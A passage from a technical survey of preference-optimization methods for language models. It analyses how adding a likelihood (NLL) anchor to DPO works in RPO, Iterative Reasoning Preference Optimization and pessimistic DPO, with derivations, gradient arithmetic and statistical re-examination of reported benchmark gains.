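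$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here L_D(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward r on the preference pairs. The inner minimization finds a reward that is low for the policy's responses relative to the baseline's. L_D rises if that reward contradicts the labels, and η sets the trade-off between lowering the policy's relative reward and fitting the labels. With a very small η, the worst-case reward can depart from the best fit only where the pairs carry little information. The baseline is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the level of a reward has no meaning on its own.

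Three steps turn this into a loss on the language model.

1. If the class of possible reward functions is well behaved (compact, and convex or nearly so), the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter. For a fixed r, the best policy is then the familiar one proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), and its KL-penalized reward equals β·log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.
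2. What remains is a problem in r alone: minimize L_D(r) plus η times the average of β·log Z − r(x, y₀) over baseline responses.
3. Writing r as β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log Z, as DPO does, cancels log Z. L_D becomes the DPO loss, and the penalty becomes −ηβ·log π(y₀) plus a constant.

The factor β enters the anchor weight in the last step because the argument sets the penalty in units of reward, not log-probability. The equivalence assumes that the model can represent any policy that gives positive probability only to responses the reference policy can produce. A network with shared parameters satisfies this assumption only approximately.

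### What the theorem requires of the anchor and the weight

The guarantee compares RPO's result with any target policy π that the data cover. To define coverage, write Δ_r(y, y₀) for the difference in reward between two responses under r, and Δ* for the same difference under the true reward. The coverage coefficient is

$$C=\sup_{r}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\Delta^{*}-\Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(\Delta^{*}-\Delta_r)^2\big]}}$$

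or zero if that is larger. The numerator is the average error in comparing the target with the baseline, and the denominator is the typical error on the pairs in the dataset. C is finite as long as a reward function that is nearly right on the pairs cannot be badly wrong about how the target compares with the baseline.

The preference data must therefore cover the anchor data. The chosen responses are the natural candidate, while samples from the initial model qualify only if the pairs cover them too. Human-written text is less likely to meet this condition. The Reddit summaries that SLiC-HF uses as an anchor meet it only if we can also learn about summaries of that kind from the comparisons. The argument does not apply to InstructGPT's pretraining passages, because they do not answer the prompts.

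The condition does not require the baseline responses to be good. Formally, the rejected responses would qualify too, because the pairs cover them just as well. The theorem holds without a quality requirement because the weight goes to zero as the data grow. With a fixed dataset and weight, the term still pulls the model toward whatever the anchor contains, so the advice to imitate good responses rests on common sense, not on the theorem.

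For N preference pairs and rewards between 0 and R, the theorem sets

$$\beta=\frac{1}{\sqrt N},\qquad \eta=\frac{1}{(1+e^{R})^{2}}\sqrt{\frac{24\,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}$$

where 𝒩 measures the size of the class of reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Both quantities shrink as 1/√N, so λ = ηβ shrinks as 1/N, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. A hundred times more data means an anchor weight a hundred times smaller. With these settings, RPO's expected true reward falls short of the target's by an amount proportional to at most 1/√N. The bound is looser for targets that the data cover poorly or that lie far from the reference policy.

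The formula doesn't help in picking a number, because nobody knows R or 𝒩 for a seven-billion-parameter model, and raising R from 1 to 5 lowers the prescribed η by a factor of about 1,600. Only the qualitative advice is usable. The weight should be small, decrease as the preference data grow, and move together with β.

### The three-response example, with and without the term

The earlier example had responses a, b and c with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, a reference policy of (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and a single pair in which a beats b. Since the reference policy treats a and b alike, the RPO loss with the chosen response as anchor is

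$$\mathcal{L}=\log\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)-\lambda\log\pi(a)$$

The first part, the DPO loss, is still zero whenever π(b) = 0, but the second part is zero only when π(a) = 1. With any λ above zero, the combined loss therefore has a single minimum at (1, 0, 0), which is also the solution Liu and colleagues list for RPO. This solution has a true reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for the DPO solution.

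The worst-case argument leads to the same answer. A reward function that rates a at the top of the range and c at the bottom is consistent with the only label. Under that function, a policy that splits its probability evenly between a and c scores half the range lower on average than the baseline, which always produces a. A policy that always produces a matches the baseline under any reward function.

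However, the example shows only that the DPO loss permits the bad solution, not that training reaches it. If each response had its own freely adjustable score, a DPO gradient step would raise the score of a, lower that of b by the same amount and leave that of c unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, π(a) would then rise toward 1 even without an NLL term. To reach the bad solution, training must push c up as b goes down. This can happen in a language model because responses share parameters, as Razin and colleagues showed in one-token experiments.

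A variation on the example shows the drawback of the likelihood term. The rewards of a and b differ by 0.5, so under Bradley-Terry a should beat b only 62% of the time, which a single label represents poorly. Suppose the dataset instead holds many comparisons, with a chosen in 62% of them and b in 38%, and let β = 0.1. DPO then fits the labels with π(a) about 148 times π(b), but still does not determine π(c). The results below come from minimizing the combined loss exactly.

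| η | λ | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0 | Undetermined | π(a)/148 | Undetermined | Anywhere from about 0 to 0.997 |
| 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 |

The small weight removes c and barely changes the balance between a and b. The weight a hundred times larger also removes c, but it pulls the model back toward the raw mix of winners, which includes many mediocre responses that won by luck. This is a good reason to prefer a small λ, though a small λ is more likely to be enough in a toy problem, where training can run until the loss reaches its minimum.

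### How η and β act on the gradient

When the anchor is the chosen response of the same pair, differentiating the loss gives the push on each log-probability:

$$\text{chosen: }\;\beta\big(\eta+\sigma(-m)\big),\qquad \text{rejected: }\;-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

In plain DPO, the pushes on the chosen and rejected responses are equal and opposite. RPO adds ηβ to the chosen push, making it 1 + η/σ(−m) times as large as the rejected push. β multiplies both pushes, so it cancels from their ratio. Liu and colleagues describe β as changing only the scale of the gradient and η as changing its direction.

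That holds at a given margin, but over a whole run β also affects the ratio indirectly, because m is β times the widening of the log-probability gap. With a larger β, the same widening produces a larger margin, so σ(−m) shrinks sooner and the likelihood term gains relative weight. The cancellation also depends on tying the weight to β, since doubling β with λ fixed halves η.

The imitation part, η, stays constant, while the preference part, σ(−m), shrinks as m grows. They are equal when m = ln((1 − η)/η). For η = 0.005, that is ln 199 ≈ 5.3, where the model's implied probability that the chosen response wins is 99.5%.

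| Margin m | Preference part σ(−m) | Share of the chosen push that comes from the NLL term | Widening of the gap at β = 0.01 | Widening at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1% | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| 1 | 0.269 | 2% | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 4% | 200 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 22% | 400 | 80 |
| 5.3 | 0.005 | 50% | 529 | 106 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 85% | 700 | 140 |

In actual runs, the average margin stays far from the crossover. The model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a DPO run on UltraFeedback, the preference dataset Liu and colleagues also use, reports a mean margin of 0.66 on held-out pairs. The card for *Zephyr-7B-DPO-Full*, which has the same learning rate and batch size as the RPO experiments, reports 0.998. At those margins, an NLL term with η = 0.005 supplies less than 2% of the push on the chosen response. The term therefore cannot dominate on typical pairs, though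 some pairs will have much larger margins than the mean.

Whether so small a push can stop the chosen response from losing probability depends on how much the two responses share. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to

$$\big(\eta+\sigma(-m)\big)\,\|g_c\|^2-\sigma(-m)\,g_c\cdot g_r$$

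The chosen response becomes less likely when g_c·g_r is more than 1 + η/σ(−m) times ‖g_c‖². For DPO the threshold is 1. With m = 1, it is 1.019 for η = 0.005 and 2.86 for η = 0.5. On a single pair, the smaller weight therefore prevents the drop only when g_c·g_r is barely above ‖g_c‖². It may have a larger effect over a whole dataset, because the likelihood updates all favour text like the chosen responses and can reinforce one another, while the preference updates may partly cancel. The size of that effect can't be determined from the formula.

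### Which weight the experiments used

Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with about seven billion parameters, copying the set-up of two released chat models that had been trained with DPO.

- **Beta series.** The reference policy was a Mistral model fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated. The preference data were UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 prompts, for one epoch.
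- **Gemma series.** The reference policy was a Gemma model fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples. The preference data were Argilla's DPO-Mix-7K, roughly 7,000 pairs, for two epochs.

The text gives η = 0.005 for both the beta and gemma series. One version of the paper also has a row called "eta" in its table of training settings, with values of 0.01 for the beta series and 0.05 for the gemma series. That row is almost certainly β, because the NeurIPS version labels the same numbers β and the table lists the settings other than η.

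They adapted their code from the Alignment Handbook, Hugging Face's collection of training recipes, and those recipes support the same conclusion. In eengad's *Question*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, the developer of another Zephyr-style model gives β = 0.01 for the Handbook's original recipe and thinks the newer default is 0.05. A Gemma model trained with the Handbook on the same 7K dataset, lewtun's *gemma-7b-dpo-full-mix1-beta-0.05*, has the newer value in its name. A commit to ZHLiu627's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, from an account that appears to belong to the first author, is labeled "RDPO-7b-beta0.01-eta0.001". β and η were evidently separate parameters, with β = 0.01 for a model of this kind. They may have considered other combinations, because the same account holds an empty repository, ZHLiu627's *zephyr-7b-rdpo-full-eta0.005-beta0.1*.

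If the code follows the published formula, the anchor weights were those in the third row below. If it instead multiplies the NLL term by η alone, the weights were 20 to 100 times larger, and the term would have noticeably affected training from the first step.

| | Beta series | Gemma series |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| η | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| λ = ηβ, as published | 0.00005 | 0.00025 |
| Crossover margin | 5.3 | 5.3 |
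| λ if the code applies η directly | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Crossover margin in that case | 0 | 2.2 |

The published formula is the more likely reading because it is the stated algorithm. Its weights also apply to the NLL summed over tokens, because Liu and colleagues describe a token-averaged loss as a new variant in a later experiment. But the second reading has some support. They find that the chosen responses' log-probability is notably higher under RPO than under DPO during training in both series. That is easier to explain if the term supplied half of the initial push on the chosen response in the beta series and a sixth in the gemma series than if it supplied 1% in both.

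Neither reading follows the theorem's scaling, under which going from about 60,000 pairs to 7,000 should raise η by a factor of about 2.9 and λ by 8.6. The experiments kept η constant, and λ rose fivefold in the published form only because the recipe for the smaller dataset used a larger β.

### How large the gains over DPO are

Liu and colleagues first compared the models on 200 held-out prompts from the same distribution as the training data. They had GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers and dropped the cases where it gave no usable verdict, which left 150. RPO won 56% of comparisons against DPO in the beta series and 54% in the gemma series. Some other win rates in the table correspond to half-wins out of 150, so ties evidently count as half a win.

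With 150 comparisons and no ties, the win rate between two equally good models has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. The 56% is 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and the 54% is 1.0 above. Their 95% intervals, 48% to 64% and 46% to 62%, both include 50%. Ties reduce the standard error, but at least 66 of the 150 comparisons would have to be ties for the 56% to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Pooling the two series gives 55% of 300 comparisons, which is 1.7 standard errors above 50%. If RPO's true win rate were 56%, an experiment would need about 540 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it.

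The two public benchmarks also use GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench scores answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's answers. It also has a length-controlled version that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Series | Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | Reference policy | 5.088 | 4.69% | 7.19% |
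| Beta | Released DPO model | 7.200 | 10.99% | 13.20% |
| Beta | DPO | 7.278 | 17.27% | 21.15% |
| Beta | RPO | 7.381 | 21.01% | 23.28% |
| Gemma | Reference policy | 7.266 | 4.61% | 8.35% |
| Gemma | Released DPO model | 7.719 | 12.14% | 14.78% |
| Gemma | DPO | 7.688 | 13.69% | 15.36% |
| Gemma | RPO | 7.916 | 13.85% | 15.51% |

RPO scores higher than DPO in all six comparisons. The largest gap is in the raw AlpacaEval win rate in the beta series, 3.7 points, which is about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two models' results as independent. A test paired by prompt might well find it significant. The length-controlled gap in the same series is 2.1 points, or 1.0 standard error. In the gemma series, the raw gap of 0.16 points is about one prompt out of 805.

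Head-to-head results on the benchmarks are similar. In the beta series, RPO wins 57.8% of MT-Bench comparisons against DPO. This is 2.0 standard errors above 50% if all 160 answers are independent, but the answers come in pairs from 80 questions, and with 80 independent observations it would be 1.4. In the gemma series, RPO wins 52.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons (1.1 standard errors above 50%), or 51.3% with length control.

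These calculations account only for the choice of prompts. Each model comes from one training run with one random seed, and the paper reports no error bars, for reasons of time and cost given in its NeurIPS checklist. The released beta model was trained with DPO from the same reference policy and on the same preference dataset as the paper's own DPO model, but its length-controlled win rate is 8 points lower, nearly four times the gap between DPO and RPO. Differences in the recipe probably explain most of the 8-point difference, so a modest change to DPO's own settings could have a larger effect than the NLL term.

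Tuning also favoured RPO somewhat. Liu and colleagues chose η by validation loss on part of the test split that they did not use for evaluation, but kept β at the recipe's value for both methods, so they tuned one parameter for RPO and none for DPO. If the validation loss included the NLL term, it would have biased the choice toward a small η, because a larger weight raises the loss even when the model is no worse.

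The most favourable results come from a second set of runs on the gemma series, evaluated on mathematics, reasoning and coding. These runs used OpenRLHF, another open-source training library, with β = 0.5 and an NLL term averaged over tokens with a coefficient of 0.2. The model card for the DPO baseline, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-gemma-dpo-avg*, describes the baseline as the same method with the SFT coefficient set to zero. If 0.2 is λ itself and the DPO part sums over tokens, then for a 200-token response this is equivalent to λ = 0.001 on the summed scale and η = 0.002, which is not far from the earlier value.

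| Benchmark | Reference policy | Released DPO model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4% | 47.3% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 75.0% | 77.6% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ARC Challenge | 45.8% | 48.6% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 50.3% | 54.5% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| MBPP, stricter tests | 44.2% | 44.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so RPO's gain of 4.6 points over DPO is about 2.4 standard errors. The gain of 3.4 points on ARC Easy, which has 2,376 questions, is about 2.8. Both gains are larger than the choice of test questions would easily produce. The other three differences are nil or slight, and the 2.4 points on the stricter coding tests amount to nine programs out of 378. Against the released DPO model, RPO's lead on GSM8K shrinks to 2.6 points, or 1.3 standard errors. DPO left the GSM8K score unchanged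 from the reference policy, so a benefit from the likelihood term is plausible there, but repeated runs with different seeds would be needed to separate it from chance variation between training runs.

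## Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization: the model's own correct answers as the anchor

RPO's gain on school mathematics came from anchoring on whichever response had won its comparison. In mathematics a stricter filter is available, because a program can compare a solution's final answer with the known one. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this check to build preference pairs from the model's own attempts, and anchored on the correct ones. (Their short name for the method, Iterative RPO, has nothing to do with Regularized Preference Optimization.)

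### The procedure and the loss

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and repeated four steps in each round. The numbers here are for GSM8K.

1. Sample 30 solutions to every training problem, each a chain of reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. Mark a solution correct if its final answer matches the dataset's. Nothing checks the reasoning.
3. Pair correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to ten pairs per problem, and drop the problems that the model never got wrong. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.
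4. Train with DPO plus an NLL term on the correct solution, using the current model as the reference policy. The resulting model starts the next round.

Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization also adds the dataset's human-written solution to the correct pool, because the model fails some problems in all 30 attempts. On those problems the human solution is the chosen response in every pair, so the anchor is partly human-written text, especially where the model is weakest.

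The loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{\log\pi(y_c)}{|y_c|}$$

where |y_c| is the number of tokens in the chosen solution. Pang and colleagues tried anchor weights λ of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the first round and used 1 in all experiments, without reporting accuracies for the others. They tried KL coefficients β from 0.05 to 1 and used 0.1 on GSM8K.

The loss averages only the NLL term over tokens, so for a 200-token solution λ = 1 equals 0.005 on the summed scale, while the initial DPO push on the chosen response is β/2 = 0.05. The NLL term therefore starts at a tenth of the strength of the preference term, and the two become equal when the log-probability gap has widened by 29 nats, a margin of about 2.9. In Liu and colleagues' notation, this weighting corresponds to η = 0.05, ten times the value they use.

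Cho and colleagues criticize the combined loss, arguing that with the common settings β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the NLL gradient on the chosen response is at least ten times the DPO gradient. This is true when the NLL term is summed over tokens. With Pang and colleagues' averaged term and a 200-token solution, the DPO gradient is instead ten times the NLL gradient at the start of training.

### Results with and without the NLL term

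Besides GSM8K, Pang and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Each row below shows test set accuracy with a single answer per question.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised training on the chosen responses | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
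| Supervised training on the chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO plus NLL, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Two rounds | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Three rounds | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Four rounds | 81.6% | not run | not run |

After one round, adding the NLL term to DPO raises accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. These gains are about six and seven standard errors, counting only the variation from which test questions were chosen. The 2.0-point gain on ARC-Challenge is only 1.3 standard errors. Pang and colleagues made this comparison only for the first round, so the later gains show that repeating the procedure helps, but not whether the NLL term still does. Fresh samples mattered on GSM8K, where two rounds reached 78.0% and a single round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%.

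Supervised training before DPO did not replace the NLL term. On GSM8K, supervised training brought accuracy to 65.2%, and DPO then lowered it to 60.3%. On MATH, accuracy fell from 16.8% after supervised training to 10.5% after DPO, below the starting model. With the NLL term in the loss, GSM8K accuracy was 73.1% with or without the supervised stage.

The log-probability curves partly explain this. On GSM8K, the chosen responses became less likely during DPO, especially after the supervised stage, and more likely when the loss included the NLL term. The gap between chosen and rejected responses kept widening in both cases. But on ARC-Challenge and MATH, the chosen responses' log-probability rose slightly even under plain DPO, and the NLL term still added 5.3 points on MATH. So the term can help even when DPO alone doesn't make the chosen responses less likely.

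*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers a reason why plain DPO does badly on mathematics. A correct answer is always preferred to an incorrect one, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent that certainty only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss therefore keeps pushing the incorrect solution's probability toward zero, whatever the value of β. Correct and incorrect solutions share many tokens, so this also lowers the probability of steps that a correct solution needs. The NLL term does not remove this pressure, but it raises the probability of those shared steps wherever they occur in a correct solution.

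### What the anchor and the pairs each contribute

Supervised training on the chosen responses uses only the anchor, plain DPO uses only the preference pairs, and the combined loss uses both. The table gives gains in percentage points over the starting model, which uses neither.

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | +9.6 | +2.0 | +4.3 |
| Pairs only | +6.2 | +5.0 | −0.1 |
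| Sum of the two | +15.8 | +7.0 | +4.2 |
| Combined loss, one round | +17.5 | +7.0 | +5.2 |

The gains from the anchor and the pairs are close to additive. The combined loss's gain exceeds their sum by 1.7 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH, which is within the noise of the test sets. On MATH, nearly all of the gain comes from the anchor, and the pairs add 0.9 points to it, about 1.2 standard errors. On ARC-Challenge, most of the gain comes from the pairs. This split is approximate, because supervised training alone can move the model further than a small NLL term inside a DPO run.

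Pang and colleagues' curves suggest why the pairs help. When they trained only on correct GSM8K solutions, the incorrect solutions also became more likely, and stayed nearly as likely as the correct ones. A wrong solution often differs from a right one in a single step, so raising the likelihood of one raises the other's too, while the DPO term widens the gap between their likelihoods.

### Why this anchor is relatively safe

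The correctness check keeps wrong answers out of the anchor, so even a weight that is too large makes the model imitate correct solutions. The supervised baseline, which only imitates correct solutions, improves accuracy on all three tasks.

Training on the model's own samples also keeps the pull modest. For a problem that the model solves one time in eight, about its average on MATH, the correct answers lie only ln 8 ≈ 2.1 nats from the reference policy over the entire solution. The samples are not exact draws, because Pang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the output is. On GSM8K, they raised it from 0.8 in the first two rounds to 1.3 in the last two to get enough wrong answers, since the model by then made few.

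It is less clear how much training on the model's own wording helps. Supervised training on the chosen responses reached 65.2%, compared with 63.5% for the human-written GSM8K solutions, a difference of less than one standard error. Checking for correctness may matter more than who wrote the text, since the human solutions are also correct.

### Right answers for wrong reasons, and tasks without a checker

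The check covers only the final answer, so a chain of bad reasoning that ends correctly becomes part of the anchor. This is common with multiple-choice questions. A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 77.5%, close to the starting model's 77.8% on ARC-Challenge, and about one in ten of its correct answers would be a lucky guess. The share in the training data would be higher, because the procedure drops questions that the model always gets right. On a question where the model only guesses, 7 or 8 of its 30 attempts would be correct, and each would be used as the chosen response two or three times to fill 20 pairs.

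Pang and colleagues point out this risk and conclude that the method seems robust to it because accuracy still rose. That is fair for accuracy, but they did not measure the quality of the reasoning. The NLL term also helped least on ARC-Challenge, as one would expect from a noisier anchor, though this could equally be because plain DPO did well there.

*Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) reports a related weakness in DPO on randomly chosen pairs, which slightly improved GSM8K accuracy in three families of 1.5-billion-parameter models but lowered MATH accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points. The paper's explanation is that the solution path often matters more than the final answer in MATH problems. When a verifier picked more informative incorrect solutions, DPO improved accuracy over the starting models on both benchmarks.

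Many tasks have no checkable answer. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces the checker with agreement among the model's own answers, and compares this with a variant of Pang and colleagues' method in which a reward model selects the pairs. On GSM8K, one round of the agreement method beat the starting model by 22.7 points and the reward-model variant by 12.4, so the variant gained about 10 points over the starting model. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the variant lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's overall score from 11.6 to 11.3. When a reward model replaces the checker, its errors carry over to the anchor, even though the likelihood term was meant to guard against those errors.

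### Later tests of the NLL term in reasoning

Later work confirms that plain DPO is risky in mathematics. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), it slightly lowered the accuracy of two mathematics models, slightly improved a third, and cut a Qwen2-7B model's accuracy from 53.9% on MATH and 88.3% on GSM8K to around 20%. Some developers have adopted Pang and colleagues' remedy for this reason. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the technical report on the Ling models, cites them for an NLL term meant to keep good chosen responses from losing probability. In a separate stage that repairs formatting, the Ling developers instead masked everything except the formatting in the DPO loss, so that it did not penalize sound reasoning in rejected responses.

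*GroupDPO* (2026) also found an advantage for pairs over supervised training. It compared DPO plus an NLL term of weight 1 with rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on samples that pass a filter. DPO plus NLL had an average mathematics score of 51.1 against 40.4 for rejection fine-tuning on Olmo-3-7B, and 59.4 against 50.2 on Olmo-3.1-32B, but only 21.4 against 20.2 on Gemma-3-4B.

Direct tests of the NLL term are fewer and less favourable. The most relevant is in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, July 2025). On GSM8K, supervised training raised Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct from 36.3% to 44.3%, and DPO then lowered it to 35.4%, the same pattern as in Pang and colleagues' results. Adding an NLL term to DPO gave a modest improvement on GSM8K but no consistent one on a second task. The paper calls that task summarization, but it uses a sample of 5,000 pairs from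 UltraFeedback, scored by win rate, so the contrast is between checked mathematics answers and general chat preferences.

The mathematics anchor in this experiment also came from a different source. Jian and colleagues used the same check as Pang and colleagues, but collected the correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a larger reasoning model, instead of the model being trained. Their proposed method, which reached 49.3%, also contains a likelihood term, which penalizes the gap between the supervised loss and the lowest value that loss could reach. Accuracy improved as they raised the weight on this penalty, then fell slightly when the weight became too large. The method also penalizes gradient sizes separately, so the result cannot be attributed to the likelihood term alone.

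Cho and colleagues found no benefit from adding NLL to DPO when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraInteract, a public dataset of reasoning pairs. DPO plus NLL scored 26.91% on GSM8K and DPO alone scored 27.45%, a difference of about seven problems out of 1,319. One run of each method is weak evidence about small effects, but an 11-point gain like Pang and colleagues' would have been obvious.

*GroupDPO* suggests that the NLL term may matter mostly as protection against a bad β. In its sweep on Gemma-3-4B, one setting without the term averaged 10.8 on mathematics. The other settings, with and without the term, averaged between 20.3 and 22.3, and the best did not use it. *Efficient Long CoT Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025) tried weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on two models and three mathematics benchmarks, and 0.3 was best in five of the six cases. However, it reports no run with a weight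 of zero, and its MATH scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 problems and a standard error of over two points.

Without the correctness filter, a supervised term's effect on reasoning is unpredictable. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on ARC-Challenge. Compared with the starting model, DPO lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score by 3.4 points, while DPO with a supervised term raised it by 6.1. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both methods lowered the score by 4 to 5 points. OLMo-7B-SFT lost 0.9 points under DPO and 4.2 with the added term.

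In the set-up Pang and colleagues used, both responses already have reasonably high probability under the model. Pang and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the NLL term is needed when the responses come from elsewhere. Jian and colleagues and Cho and colleagues got weaker results with responses from elsewhere, but they also used models less than a hundredth the size of Llama-2-70B, so their results do not show which difference matters.

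## The starting model as the anchor

Pang and colleagues used only the model's correct answers as the anchor. If a developer keeps every sample, right or wrong, the anchor is the reference policy itself. The NLL term then equals KL(π_ref‖π) plus a constant, which is minimized when the model doesn't change. Liu and colleagues' theory allows the reference policy as the anchor.

The DPO loss already has a KL coefficient β that is meant to keep the model close to the reference policy. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) argue that this constraint is weak when each pair has a single label, because a larger β slows the growth of the margin but does not limit it. *BAPO* (2024), a paper on forgetting in personalized models, makes the same point as Liu and colleagues, that DPO's KL penalty acts only on the responses in the pairs.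 A term computed on samples from the reference policy also covers other responses, so it is not redundant with β.

### What the term protects, and what it prevents

Suppose a model could set the probability of every response independently. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities in a pair, so the labels can only move probability from one member to the other. At the minimum of the combined loss, every response outside the pairs has its anchor probability, and the two members of an isolated pair have the same total probability as under the anchor. The table shows the result for the earlier example, where a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, one label says that a beats b, and β = 0.1.

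| Training | π(a), π(b), π(c) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.675 |
| Plain DPO, one of many minima | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO plus NLL on the chosen response, any λ | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| DPO plus NLL on reference samples, λ = 0.005 | 0.90, 0, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| DPO plus NLL on reference samples, λ = 0.5 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.72 |

The reference samples stop c from gaining probability, which rules out the harmful solution. They also stop c from losing any, although it is the worst response. With the larger weight, the model also barely learns the label.

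The limit is more severe for real text. Any two 200-token responses have almost no probability under the reference policy, so moving probability between them would not noticeably change the model's behaviour. DPO improves a model because training on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses, through shared parameters. This anchor resists all such changes, good or bad, so it can only limit damage, not move the model toward better responses.

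Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *IRPO* that DPO on chat preferences lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 78.1% to 51.2% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and from 62.4% to 58.1% on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test. To protect these abilities directly, a developer would also have to sample the starting model's answers to mathematics and knowledge questions. Samples for the preference prompts alone would protect them only indirectly, as InstructGPT's KL penalty on customer prompts did.

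Rehearsing other material during preference training is a related idea. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which updates a model's factual knowledge, general preference data make up half of the training set. The preference stage lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 0.008, compared with 0.063 for the continued pretraining before it. However, the other preference losses tested had similarly small drops, and the paper does not isolate the effect of rehearsal. The rehearsed data are also preference pairs, not the starting model's own outputs.

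### Pessimistic DPO

Fisch and colleagues tested the reference-sample anchor directly. Their derivation resembles that of Liu and colleagues, with the reference policy as the baseline. Take a set of plausible reward functions and, for each one, the policy that is optimal under the usual KL penalty. The policy with the best worst-case advantage over the baseline is then the one in this set with the smallest forward KL from the reference policy. Relaxing the requirement that the reward fit the data exactly gives a loss they call pessimistic DPO:

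$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

To see what the added term does, they treat both responses in a pair as samples from the reference policy. The term then pushes the rejected response's log-probability up with strength λ, while DPO pushes it down with strength βσ(−m). The two balance when σ(−m) = λ/β, so the margin settles at

$$m=\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}-1\right)$$

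With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the log-odds of preferring the chosen response are ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which is a 90% preference. With β = 1 and the same λ, they are ln 99 ≈ 4.6, or 99%. The λ term limits how confident the model can become about a single label, which β alone does not do.

The experiment used Reddit summaries with a deliberate length bias. Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on the human comparisons and relabelled every pair with it, so they could score the results against a known reward. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The policies were small PaLM 2 models fine-tuned on human-written summaries. During the 10,000 training steps, λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, and β was chosen by a search between 0.01 and 100.

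As the formula suggests, the term kept the model closer to the reference policy and reduced the fall in the likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected responses, although it was computed on neither. There is much less evidence that it improved the summaries. Fisch and colleagues plot the oracle reward of pessimistic DPO beside that of plain DPO, but they give no numbers or significance test for that comparison. They report that pessimistic DPO had no benefit over their distillation methods, which train the policy to reproduce the reward differences predicted by a separate reward model. The distillation methods significantly outperformed DPO when the longer summary was preferred in at most half of the pairs.

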